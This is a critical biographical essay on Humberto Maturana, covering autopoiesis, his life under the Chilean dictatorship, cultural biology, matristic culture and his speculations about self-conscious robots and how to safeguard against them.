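Maturana described a living thing as a circular organization that makes or maintains its own components. To stay alive, it must act in ways that maintain this organization. He defined cognition as acting in this way, so he claimed that "living as a process is a process of cognition". He applied this to all organisms, with or without a nervous system. By this definition, a cell that captures light for photosynthesis is engaged in cognition. A nervous system widens the range of things an organism can respond to by making it sensitive to relations. For example, the cells in a cat's eye absorb light,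 but the cat needs the pattern of activity across many cells to respond to a bird.

Readers can accept Maturana's biology and still find this definition too broad, since it makes knowing and staying alive the same by stipulation. Maturana declined to define his terms formally at the outset, trusting that the consistency of the whole theory would justify them, but a consistent theory can still use a word for the wrong thing. In the essay he also describes organisms as making predictions and representations, which is hard to reconcile with a closed nervous system. He later regretted letting friends persuade him to write about causes as well.

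### Defining autopoiesis

Varela returned to Chile in 1970 with a doctorate from Harvard to teach at the university. He had probably met Maturana before he left, since the mathematician Jorge Soto remembered him as a student in the science programme during the 1960s, though Fundación Futuro (2021) says they first met after his return.

Varela told Maturana that if circular organization was enough to characterise living things, they should be able to state it more formally. Maturana agreed, but wanted a complete description in words first. Neither liked the phrase "circular organization". Maturana found a replacement after talking with a friend, José María Bulnes, about Don Quixote's choice between *praxis*, or action, and *poiesis*, or creation. He combined the second word with the Greek for "self" to make "autopoiesis". He dated this conversation to 1970 in the Telepolis interview, but seemed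 to date it to 1972 in his introduction to the book. He and Varela had a long manuscript on autopoiesis by the end of 1971, so the earlier date is closer.

A network of processes that produces molecules is autopoietic if it meets two conditions:

1. The molecules interact so as to produce the same network that produced them.
2. The molecules also form the boundary that makes the network a distinct unit.

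The network is closed in that its own operation regenerates it. It is still open to matter, since a cell must take in food and get rid of waste.

A cell meets both conditions. Its reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and without the membrane the reacting chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. A car factory meets neither, because it makes cars, while its machines and walls come from outside builders and suppliers. Maturana called such a system allopoietic. A crystal is a harder case, since it grows and has a sharp boundary made of its own material. But a salt crystal fails the first condition, because it only arranges ions that were already in the solution rather than producing them.

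Maturana and Varela's definition of living systems as autopoietic does not mention reproduction, so a sterile mule counts as living. Maturana regarded reproduction and evolution as things that happen to living systems once they exist. He and Varela also distinguished a system's organization, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, which consists of its actual parts and all the relations between them. A cell can replace nearly every molecule it has and remain a cell, as long as its autopoietic organization continues.

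### The computer model

*Autopoiesis* (1974), a paper by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presented a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system. The model is a grid containing substrate elements, links and a catalyst. When substrate elements meet near the catalyst, they turn into a link. Links can join into a chain, which can close into a ring round the catalyst. Substrate passes through the ring, but links do not, so new links collect inside. Links in the ring occasionally decay, and loose links from inside drift into the gaps and mend them.

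In the 1990s the researcher Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the model from its published description and could not get the ring to mend itself reliably, because the loose links bonded to one another and then could not move to the gaps. The original program turned out to contain a rule, missing from the paper, that kept loose links from bonding while they were near the chain. McMullin and Varela reported this in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997). The self-repair depended on the missing rule, but its omission does not count against the definition of autopoiesis.

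Some critics have used the model to argue against the theory, because the model has the supposed features of life but is obviously not alive. Maturana replied that he had only ever meant it as an illustration. A program moves the elements like a puppeteer, he said, whereas molecules move by themselves. Varela gave more weight to this sort of work. Writing about artificial life in general, Varela (1997) argued that building a thing can help to validate an account of it.

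### Who contributed what, and the problem of societies

According to Maturana, the idea of circular organization and the word "autopoiesis" were his, and Varela pushed to make the idea more formal. The 1970 essay supports his claim to the idea, since it appeared under his name alone and already describes living things as circular. But its definition of the living organization does not mention a boundary, so that condition may have come from his work with Varela. The 1974 paper lists Varela first and presents the characterisation of autopoiesis as joint work. Varela gave his own version of the theory in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). When their essay came out in English in 1980, Maturana took sole responsibility for the introduction.

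Maturana and Varela had planned to add an appendix on society and ethics to the essay, but they never agreed on what it should contain. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, argued in his preface to the essay that social institutions are autopoietic.

Maturana rejected this use of the word. He held that a society consists of living things that keep themselves alive by interacting with one another and together form the surroundings in which each does so, and that the autopoiesis belongs to these members. If a society could be what it is without involving its members' own autopoiesis, he reasoned, their individuality and autonomy would be "intrinsically dispensable". He had been less strict in 1970, when he described a bee colony as a circular system in its own right and listed nations among systems of the same general type. Varela objected on more technical grounds in his 1979 book,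 arguing that people who call an institution autopoietic confuse autopoiesis with autonomy, which is a broader notion.

Varela's objection addresses the question more directly. A company is autonomous because it can run its own affairs, but it is not autopoietic because it does not produce the people who work for it. Maturana's argument adds a moral reason to care about the distinction, though a society may still be a society even if it treats its members as dispensable.

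### Under the dictatorship

Between 1971 and 1973 Salvador Allende's government tried to use cybernetics to help manage the Chilean economy, in a project called SYNCO. Maturana and von Foerster taught cybernetics to its engineers and administrators, according to Letelier, but did not help run it. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende.

About a week later, an air force unit armed with machine guns entered the Faculty of Sciences with a list of names that included Varela's. Juan Fernández, a professor there, told Muñoz Gálvez that he and a colleague, Luis Izquierdo, had persuaded the commander not to take the people on the list to the National Stadium, which the military was using as a prison. Varela left the country at the end of the year. Von Foerster tried from abroad to protect people who had worked on SYNCO.

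Maturana stayed after the coup, and a review of *From Being to Doing* reports that he had no alternative. He told Muñoz Gálvez that people became afraid of any conversation that might seem political, even a scientific one. The faculty cut back its seminars, and researchers who had gone to talks in every subject now went only to those in their own. He thought the coup had harmed the whole country, and the Universidad de Chile in particular.

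Gutiérrez's independent history, *Ciencias, golpe de Estado y dictadura en Chile* (2023), shows that colleagues faced persecution as well as poorly attended seminars. University prosecutors, chosen from academics who had opposed the left, brought proceedings against staff and students. Soldiers or secret police detained several scientists. Juan Rosendo Chacón, a young immunologist at the university, disappeared after his arrest in July 1974. Clivia Sotomayor, a second-year physics student in Maturana's own faculty, spent more than a year in detention.

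Maturana kept working at the university, where he founded and directed a laboratory for experimental epistemology and the biology of cognition. With Varela, he published *Autopoiesis and Cognition* in 1980 and *El árbol del conocimiento* (*The Tree of Knowledge*) in 1984. He therefore published his remarks on societies and the autonomy of their members while living under military rule, although in English and in very abstract terms.

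He was blunter after the return to democracy. In *En su tradición histórica, Chile ha sido un país de discriminación*, an interview with Rodríguez (2015), he said that the military government had reorganised education around competition and the job market. He claimed that in his own student days nearly everyone studied to give something back to the country, whereas by the late 1970s students would have said they were studying to get a job. The contrast is probably too simple, since he was comparing his memories of one generation with his impression of another.

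### The National Prize

Maturana received the National Prize for Natural Sciences in 1994. The Chilean state awards the prize under a 1992 law. According to *Premios Nacionales de Ciencias de Chile*, Museo Interactivo Mirador's official booklet on the winners, a single science prize had existed since 1969 and became three in 1992, for exact sciences, natural sciences, and applied and technological sciences. Newspapers and obituaries often say that Maturana won the "National Prize for Sciences", which no longer existed in that form by 1994.

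According to the booklet, the prizes recognise scientists for their contribution to the field. That would cover Maturana's research on anatomy and vision as well as autopoiesis, and it is unclear from the booklet which counted most in his favour.

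## The Instituto Matríztico, cultural biology and his views on machines

By the 1990s Maturana was writing less about nerve cells and more about how people live together. In 2000 he and Ximena Dávila Yáñez founded the Instituto Matríztico in Santiago to pursue this work. It has also been called the Instituto de Formación Matríztica and the Escuela Matríztica.

Nogueroles Jové describes the institute as a laboratory for studying human life across disciplines. It also ran training courses and worked with communities, companies and public bodies, helping their members reflect on how they treated one another. The founders hoped to move the wider culture away from distrust, control and competition.

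Dávila's contribution is hard to separate from Maturana's. They published at least four books together between 2008 and 2021. *The origin and conservation of self-consciousness* (Maturana Romesín, 2005) presents a set of "systemic laws" as joint work. *Cultural-biology* (Dávila Yáñez and Maturana Romesín, 2023), a paper that appeared after his death with her name first, dates the start of their joint research to more than twenty years earlier.

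Some of the ideas they taught are older than the institute. In *Conversações Matrísticas e Patriarcais*, Maturana (1993) was already contrasting matristic and patriarchal cultures. In his presentation of the essay, he thanked Gerda Verden-Zöller, his co-author on the book that contained it, for conversations about mothers and infants that gave rise to many of the essay's ideas. Dávila probably contributed more to the later theory and the teaching than to these early ideas.

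### Love, languaging and objectivity

Maturana thought of emotions as bodily dispositions that determine what a person can do at a given moment, rather than as feelings. An employee who wants a pay rise, for example, does not ask for it while the boss is angry, because an angry boss cannot respond as the employee hopes.

Love, on this view, is behaviour through which another person "arises as a legitimate other in coexistence with oneself". A person who loves in this sense does not require the other to justify being there. Someone can love a stranger in this way, and a devoted parent who constantly makes demands is not loving the child while making them. Maturana gave the example of soldiers in the First World War who talked with the enemy between the trenches and became friendly. Their commanders had to forbid it because it made the war hard to continue.

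He also claimed that social life is based on the emotion of love. This is partly a matter of definition, since he did not count relations without mutual acceptance as social. An army held together by fear is therefore not a counterexample, but for the same reason the claim does little to explain how most human groups hold together.

Maturana defined language as the coordination of coordinations of behaviour. He called it "languaging" because he saw it as something people do together, not as a code for describing things. Two people carrying a table coordinate their steps. If one of them says "lift on three", they are languaging, because the remark coordinates how they will coordinate the lifting. A mother who says "take the ball" as she hands it over draws her child into a shared activity in which the ball becomes a thing they can both single out. In the 2005 essay, Maturana wrote that this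 begins in the first four to six months of life. That may be too early, since infants usually start sharing attention to objects with adults at around nine months.

"Objectivity in parentheses" is Maturana's term for giving up any claim to know a reality independent of observers, and accepting that other people's worlds are valid in their own domains. This attitude follows from his premise that nobody can tell a perception from an illusion at the moment of having it. Maturana thought that people who leave out the parentheses, and so claim to know how things really are, are demanding obedience when they say "this is so".

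People do use claims to objectivity in this way, but someone can believe in an independent reality without doing so. That belief can even be a reason for modesty, because if the facts do not depend on what a person thinks, that person may be wrong about them.

### Cultural biology

Cultural biology is Dávila and Maturana's account of how biology and culture shape each other through conversation, by which they meant languaging interwoven with emotion. A culture arises when children learn a network of conversations by living in it and pass it on to their own children.

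One of the systemic laws is that when a group of elements begins to conserve some set of relations, everything else becomes free to change around those relations. Maturana applied this to evolution to explain how a culture might affect the body. If each generation learns a habit from the last, bodies can change over time in ways that fit the habit, until the capacity for it becomes part of normal growth.

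Something like this happened with milk drinking. In several populations, people kept dairy animals before the gene variants that let adults digest milk became common, so a custom changed which genes spread. Biologists explain this by natural selection, but Maturana thought that habits and preferences, rather than selection, guide evolution, and that the fit survive, not only the fittest. A preference can determine which traits are useful, but selection or chance still has to change how common the genes are.

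His account of human origins is more speculative. In the 2005 essay he claimed that the human lineage began more than three million years ago, in small groups of upright primates who shared food and stayed together for the pleasure of it. He thought that female sexuality had become continuous instead of seasonal, which made lasting intimacy possible, and that language arose within that intimacy. He reasoned that language must be this old because the bodily changes that let a modern child learn to speak in a year or two would have taken very many generations. That is a reason to think language is old, but not to date it to three million years ago, and fossils provide little evidence of tenderness.

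In *Hacia una era post posmoderna en las comunidades educativas*, Dávila Yáñez and Maturana Romesín (2009) applied cultural biology to schools in a programme for teachers, students, parents and school staff. They called it Amar-Educa, roughly "loving educates". They defined education as transformation in living together, in which pupils take on the way of living of the adults around them. In their view, a pupil whose biology teacher enjoys the subject and is patient with difficulties will learn to look at things as a biologist does, and will also grow into a confident adult who can collaborate. They saw the subject as the means by which teacher and pupil live together, and considered technology and teaching methods secondary.

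Dávila Yáñez and Maturana Romesín did not want schools to teach self-control, because they thought it makes children measure themselves against an outside demand. They preferred children to become aware of what they feel and to reflect on what they do. They also asked what adults had done to make children need rights. This is a good question for schools, but a child with an unloving teacher needs those rights in the meantime.

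Their biological argument for the programme goes too far in places. They wrote that an animal is a lion, a cheetah or a gorilla because of the community it lives in and not because of its genes, which they regarded as only a starting point. Their evidence was the difficulty of returning hand-reared animals to the wild. But a hand-reared lion is still a lion, even if it lacks some of the skills it would have learned from other lions, so this evidence shows only that upbringing matters.

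### Matristic culture and the archaeology behind it

The institute took its name from Maturana's idea of matristic culture, a way of living based on collaboration, sharing and equality between men and women. He did not mean rule by women. He thought domination by either sex was part of the present culture, which he called "patriarchal-matriarchal".

According to Nogueroles Jové, Maturana held that prehistoric people lived this way until between 5000 and 4000 BC, when herders arrived from Asia with a culture of hierarchy, war and appropriation. He thought the older way survived only between mothers and small children, and that adolescence is hard because children brought up to share have to join a competitive adult world.

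This history depends on archaeology, unlike his account of how children learn language. Nogueroles Jové identifies Maturana's source as *The Chalice and the Blade*, a 1987 book by the sociologist Riane Eisler. IHU (2024), a Brazilian outlet, reports that Maturana wrote a preface to it and that Eisler drew on the archaeologists Marija Gimbutas and James Mellaart. Mundo Nuevo traces the institute's name partly to Gimbutas, who described the early farming societies of "Old Europe" as peaceful, egalitarian and devoted to a Great Goddess. She thought that herders from the steppe, whom she called the Kurgan people, had destroyed these societies in three waves, beginning in about 4300, 3400 and 3000 BC. Only the first wave falls within the dates Maturana gives.

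Many archaeologists rejected her picture of Old Europe. *New Archaeology, Old Europe, and the Feminist Science Debates*, a study of her reception, reports that her work on it puzzled many colleagues because it did not seem to follow the discipline's norms. Hayden (1986), in *Old Europe sacred matriarchy or complementary opposition*, objected that the idea of peaceful matriarchies giving way to warlike patriarchies essentially restated the nineteenth-century scheme of Morgan, Marx and Engels, in which all societies pass through the same stages.

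Gimbutas also had defenders. Matriarchal Studies' *Europe and the Mediterranean*, a survey by supporters of her view, cites a 1997 anthology edited by Joan Marler and Marler's 2003 reply to the critics. The survey attributes the criticism to scholars who still assumed that early Europe was patriarchal. Even if some of them did, that would not show that Old Europe was egalitarian. Studies of ancient DNA have since strongly supported Gimbutas on another point, by showing that people from the steppe moved into Europe in large numbers from about 3000 BC, but DNA cannot show that the people already there lived without domination.

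The matristic story is also hard to reconcile with objectivity in parentheses. Maturana regarded the past as something people propose in the present to explain how they came to live as they do. If so, a patriarchal account of prehistory would be valid in its own domain, and he could not use the matristic one to show that domination arose late. His moral proposal does not need the story, however, because people can prefer collaboration to control whether or not their ancestors collaborated.

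### "Metadesign" and the question of what people want

In *Metadesign*, an essay dated 1 August 1997, Maturana answered people who thought that technology now guided evolution and that intelligent machines might replace human beings. He agreed that living things are machines in the sense that whatever happens to them depends on their structure, but he denied that technology directs human life.

Maturana argued that emotions determine which actions are open to a person at any moment. In his view, people take up a technology because of something they want, so their desires steer what happens and technology only widens the range of things they can do. He claimed that early humans kept the same techniques for thousands of years and changed them when their tastes changed. The internet connected more people than the telegraph or the telephone had, but it did not impress him, because he thought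 people would use it to do what they already wanted to do. If they lived by greed and mistrust, he thought they would continue to do so with more powerful tools.

The argument relies on Maturana's claim that people always do what they want, even when they say they are forced, because they want the consequences. By this reasoning, a worker who uses a machine to avoid dismissal wants to use it. But if people want everything they do, the fact that they wanted to do something cannot show that their desires determined the outcome rather than machines or employers.

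Maturana's theory also gives technology a larger role than he allowed. By his principle of structural coupling, using machines every day should change people, including what they want. In *Metadesign* he wrote that the nervous system's structure changes continually with the organism's interactions, but later that technology is not changing our brains. He may have meant only that people don't need a new kind of brain to cope with new technology, which is more plausible.

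His practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. People do not have to build everything they can, and those who talk of unstoppable progress may be avoiding responsibility for what they want. He accepted that someone might one day make a robot that behaved exactly like a human, with self-consciousness and spiritual concerns, and that such robots might replace us, but he wrote that he did not want that to happen.

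Maturana insisted that such a robot would still not be human, because of its history. Living things and their surroundings have changed together throughout evolution, whereas a designer deliberately creates both a robot and its fit with its surroundings. He wrote that this history, not autopoiesis, distinguishes living things from robots, though in the next sentence he softened this to "not only" autopoiesis. The stronger version conflicts with his earlier definition of life. A working cell that chemists assembled from simple molecules would be autopoietic, and therefore alive by that definition, even though it had no ancestors.

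### Self-conscious robots

In the 2005 essay, Maturana answered four questions that Heinz von Foerster had asked him many years before. (In its foreword, Maturana says they met in Leiden in 1962, a year earlier than the date usually given.) One was whether robots can be self-conscious. Maturana answered that they can, if people build them suitably and the robots go through the right kind of history with others.

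This follows from his account of the self. A mother playing with her child touches and names a nose, a foot and a ball, and each becomes something the two of them can single out. Eventually the child can single itself out in the same way. Maturana thought self-consciousness also requires the child to notice that it is doing so. Because both steps take place in languaging, between people, he thought it was a mistake to look for self-consciousness in the brain, although nobody can be self-conscious without one.

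If self-consciousness is a way of relating to others, nothing restricts it to brains made of cells. To be self-conscious, robots would need a structure that changes with experience, and would need to interact until they coordinated their coordinations and came to single themselves out. Maturana thought it more important to ask whether people want to make such robots, and for what purpose.

He said more about how to build one in a conversation with Ignacio Muñoz-Cristi, who worked with him as a teacher, consultant and editor. The conversation appeared in English in 2025 and in Portuguese in 2026. Muñoz-Cristi (2026), in *Antroporrobótica, robótica de décima geração e habitar humano*, says that it took place nineteen years earlier, which means 2007, or 2006 if he was counting from the English publication. It cannot have been before 2006, because Maturana mentions the fire that destroyed his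 laboratory that year.

Muñoz-Cristi's 2026 introduction adds his own discussion of recent artificial intelligence, global capitalism and a field he proposes to call anthroporobotics. *Tenth-Generation Robotics and the Civilizational Challenge*, his reply to commentators, develops these themes by distinguishing a machine's technological autonomy from an autonomy exercised in living with others. In the conversation itself, Maturana discusses the computers and robots of the mid-2000s.

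Maturana called the machine a "tenth-generation computer", a phrase he had used in a 1991 book. He first said that he had never worked out a proper design, but later said that he had made several and that they had burned in the fire. Muñoz-Cristi mentions a 1980 sketch, written with the biologist Jorge Mpodozis, that contained no algorithms or technical details. Maturana may have been thinking of sketches like this both times.

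The robot would have a body with sensors and moving parts, and a closed network of elements that act on one another as neurons do. Maturana suggested nonlinear oscillators for these elements. The network would link what happened at the sensors to what the moving parts did, and these links would change with the robot's history. It would not store a picture of the world. Maturana thought a digital computer could simulate such a network but not work in the same way. He also saw a problem with power, because each neuron supplies its own energy, and it is hard to make such small components that are also batteries.

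Muñoz-Cristi said the robots would have to "go to school" to acquire language, and Maturana agreed. Two robots that moved objects around a room might begin to coordinate their movements, and then to coordinate that coordination. Muñoz-Cristi doubted that a robot could have emotions, but Maturana saw no difficulty, because he regarded emotions as kinds of behaviour towards others. Whether robots became conscious of what they were doing would depend on how they lived.

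### Whether the robots fit his theory

These robots are compatible with his claim that autopoiesis is molecular. He said that the machine would work like a nervous system, not like a living being. A nervous system is closed in a different way from a cell, since its activity leads to more activity but does not produce the neurons. A robot could therefore have the closure of a nervous system without that of a cell.

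His claim that living is knowing is harder to reconcile with his remarks about the robot. In 1970 he had defined cognition as acting so as to maintain one's own circular organization. A robot without such an organization cannot know anything in that sense, however well it behaves. In the conversation he said that the robot's actions would look like cognition to an observer, and that cognition is always something an observer attributes. He can hold both views only by using "cognition" in two senses, one for what keeps an organism alive and the other for what an observer sees in successful behaviour. In the second sense, a robot that talks about itself could count as knowing, but knowing would no longer require living.

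The same gap appears in his account of what moves an organism to act. Even a bacterium, he said, approaches what keeps it alive and moves away from what endangers it. His robot has no life to maintain, so its designer would have to decide what it should approach and avoid. Maturana expected the robot to start with some programmed links between sensing and moving, but its preferences would then initially be the designer's, which weakens the comparison with an organism.

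Villalobos and Cea (2025), in *The Easy Problem of Conscious, Emotioning-Languaging Robots*, raise a different objection, that a robot could do everything Maturana described and still feel nothing. It would then be a zombie in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense, a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience. Maturana partly anticipated this in 2005, when he wrote that feelings belong to the privacy of living and are not what makes an act self-conscious, and that an observer cannot see what even a newborn baby feels. This explains why he did not treat feeling as a test of self-consciousness, but it does not show that the robots would feel anything. He claimed that an observer could rightly describe a robot as languaging, emotioning and self-conscious, and by these words he meant ways of behaving with others.

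Maturana did worry about what people might do with such machines. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were a poor safeguard, because laws can be broken. He asked instead what the robot's fuse would be, meaning a part that would make it die if its behaviour went beyond some limit. Muñoz-Cristi suggested bringing robots up lovingly. Maturana replied that one could also design them to be loving, but that someone could always change the design. Someone could change a fuse too. Maturana put his hope in educating children so that they would find such tampering abhorrent.

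### The last book and his death

Maturana kept publishing with Dávila into his nineties. Their last book together in his lifetime was *La revolución reflexiva* ("the reflective revolution", 2021). He died in Santiago on 6 May 2021, aged 92.

*Chilean polymath Humberto Maturana remembered* (Parada, Rossi and Rojas-Líbano, 2021) appeared as a letter in *Nature* on 10 June. "Polymath" suits him, as his honours included both a National Prize for Natural Sciences and a 2010 honorary doctorate from the University of Málaga for his contributions to education.

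Nogueroles Jové, who submitted her tribute that September, called him a revolutionary scientist-philosopher. She thought his use of words such as "love" might be one reason his ideas had not had the influence they deserved, at least in Spain. She also wrote that he and Lettvin had been nominated for the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. This may be true, but nominations stay secret for fifty years, and a nomination shows only that an eligible nominator thought well of their work.
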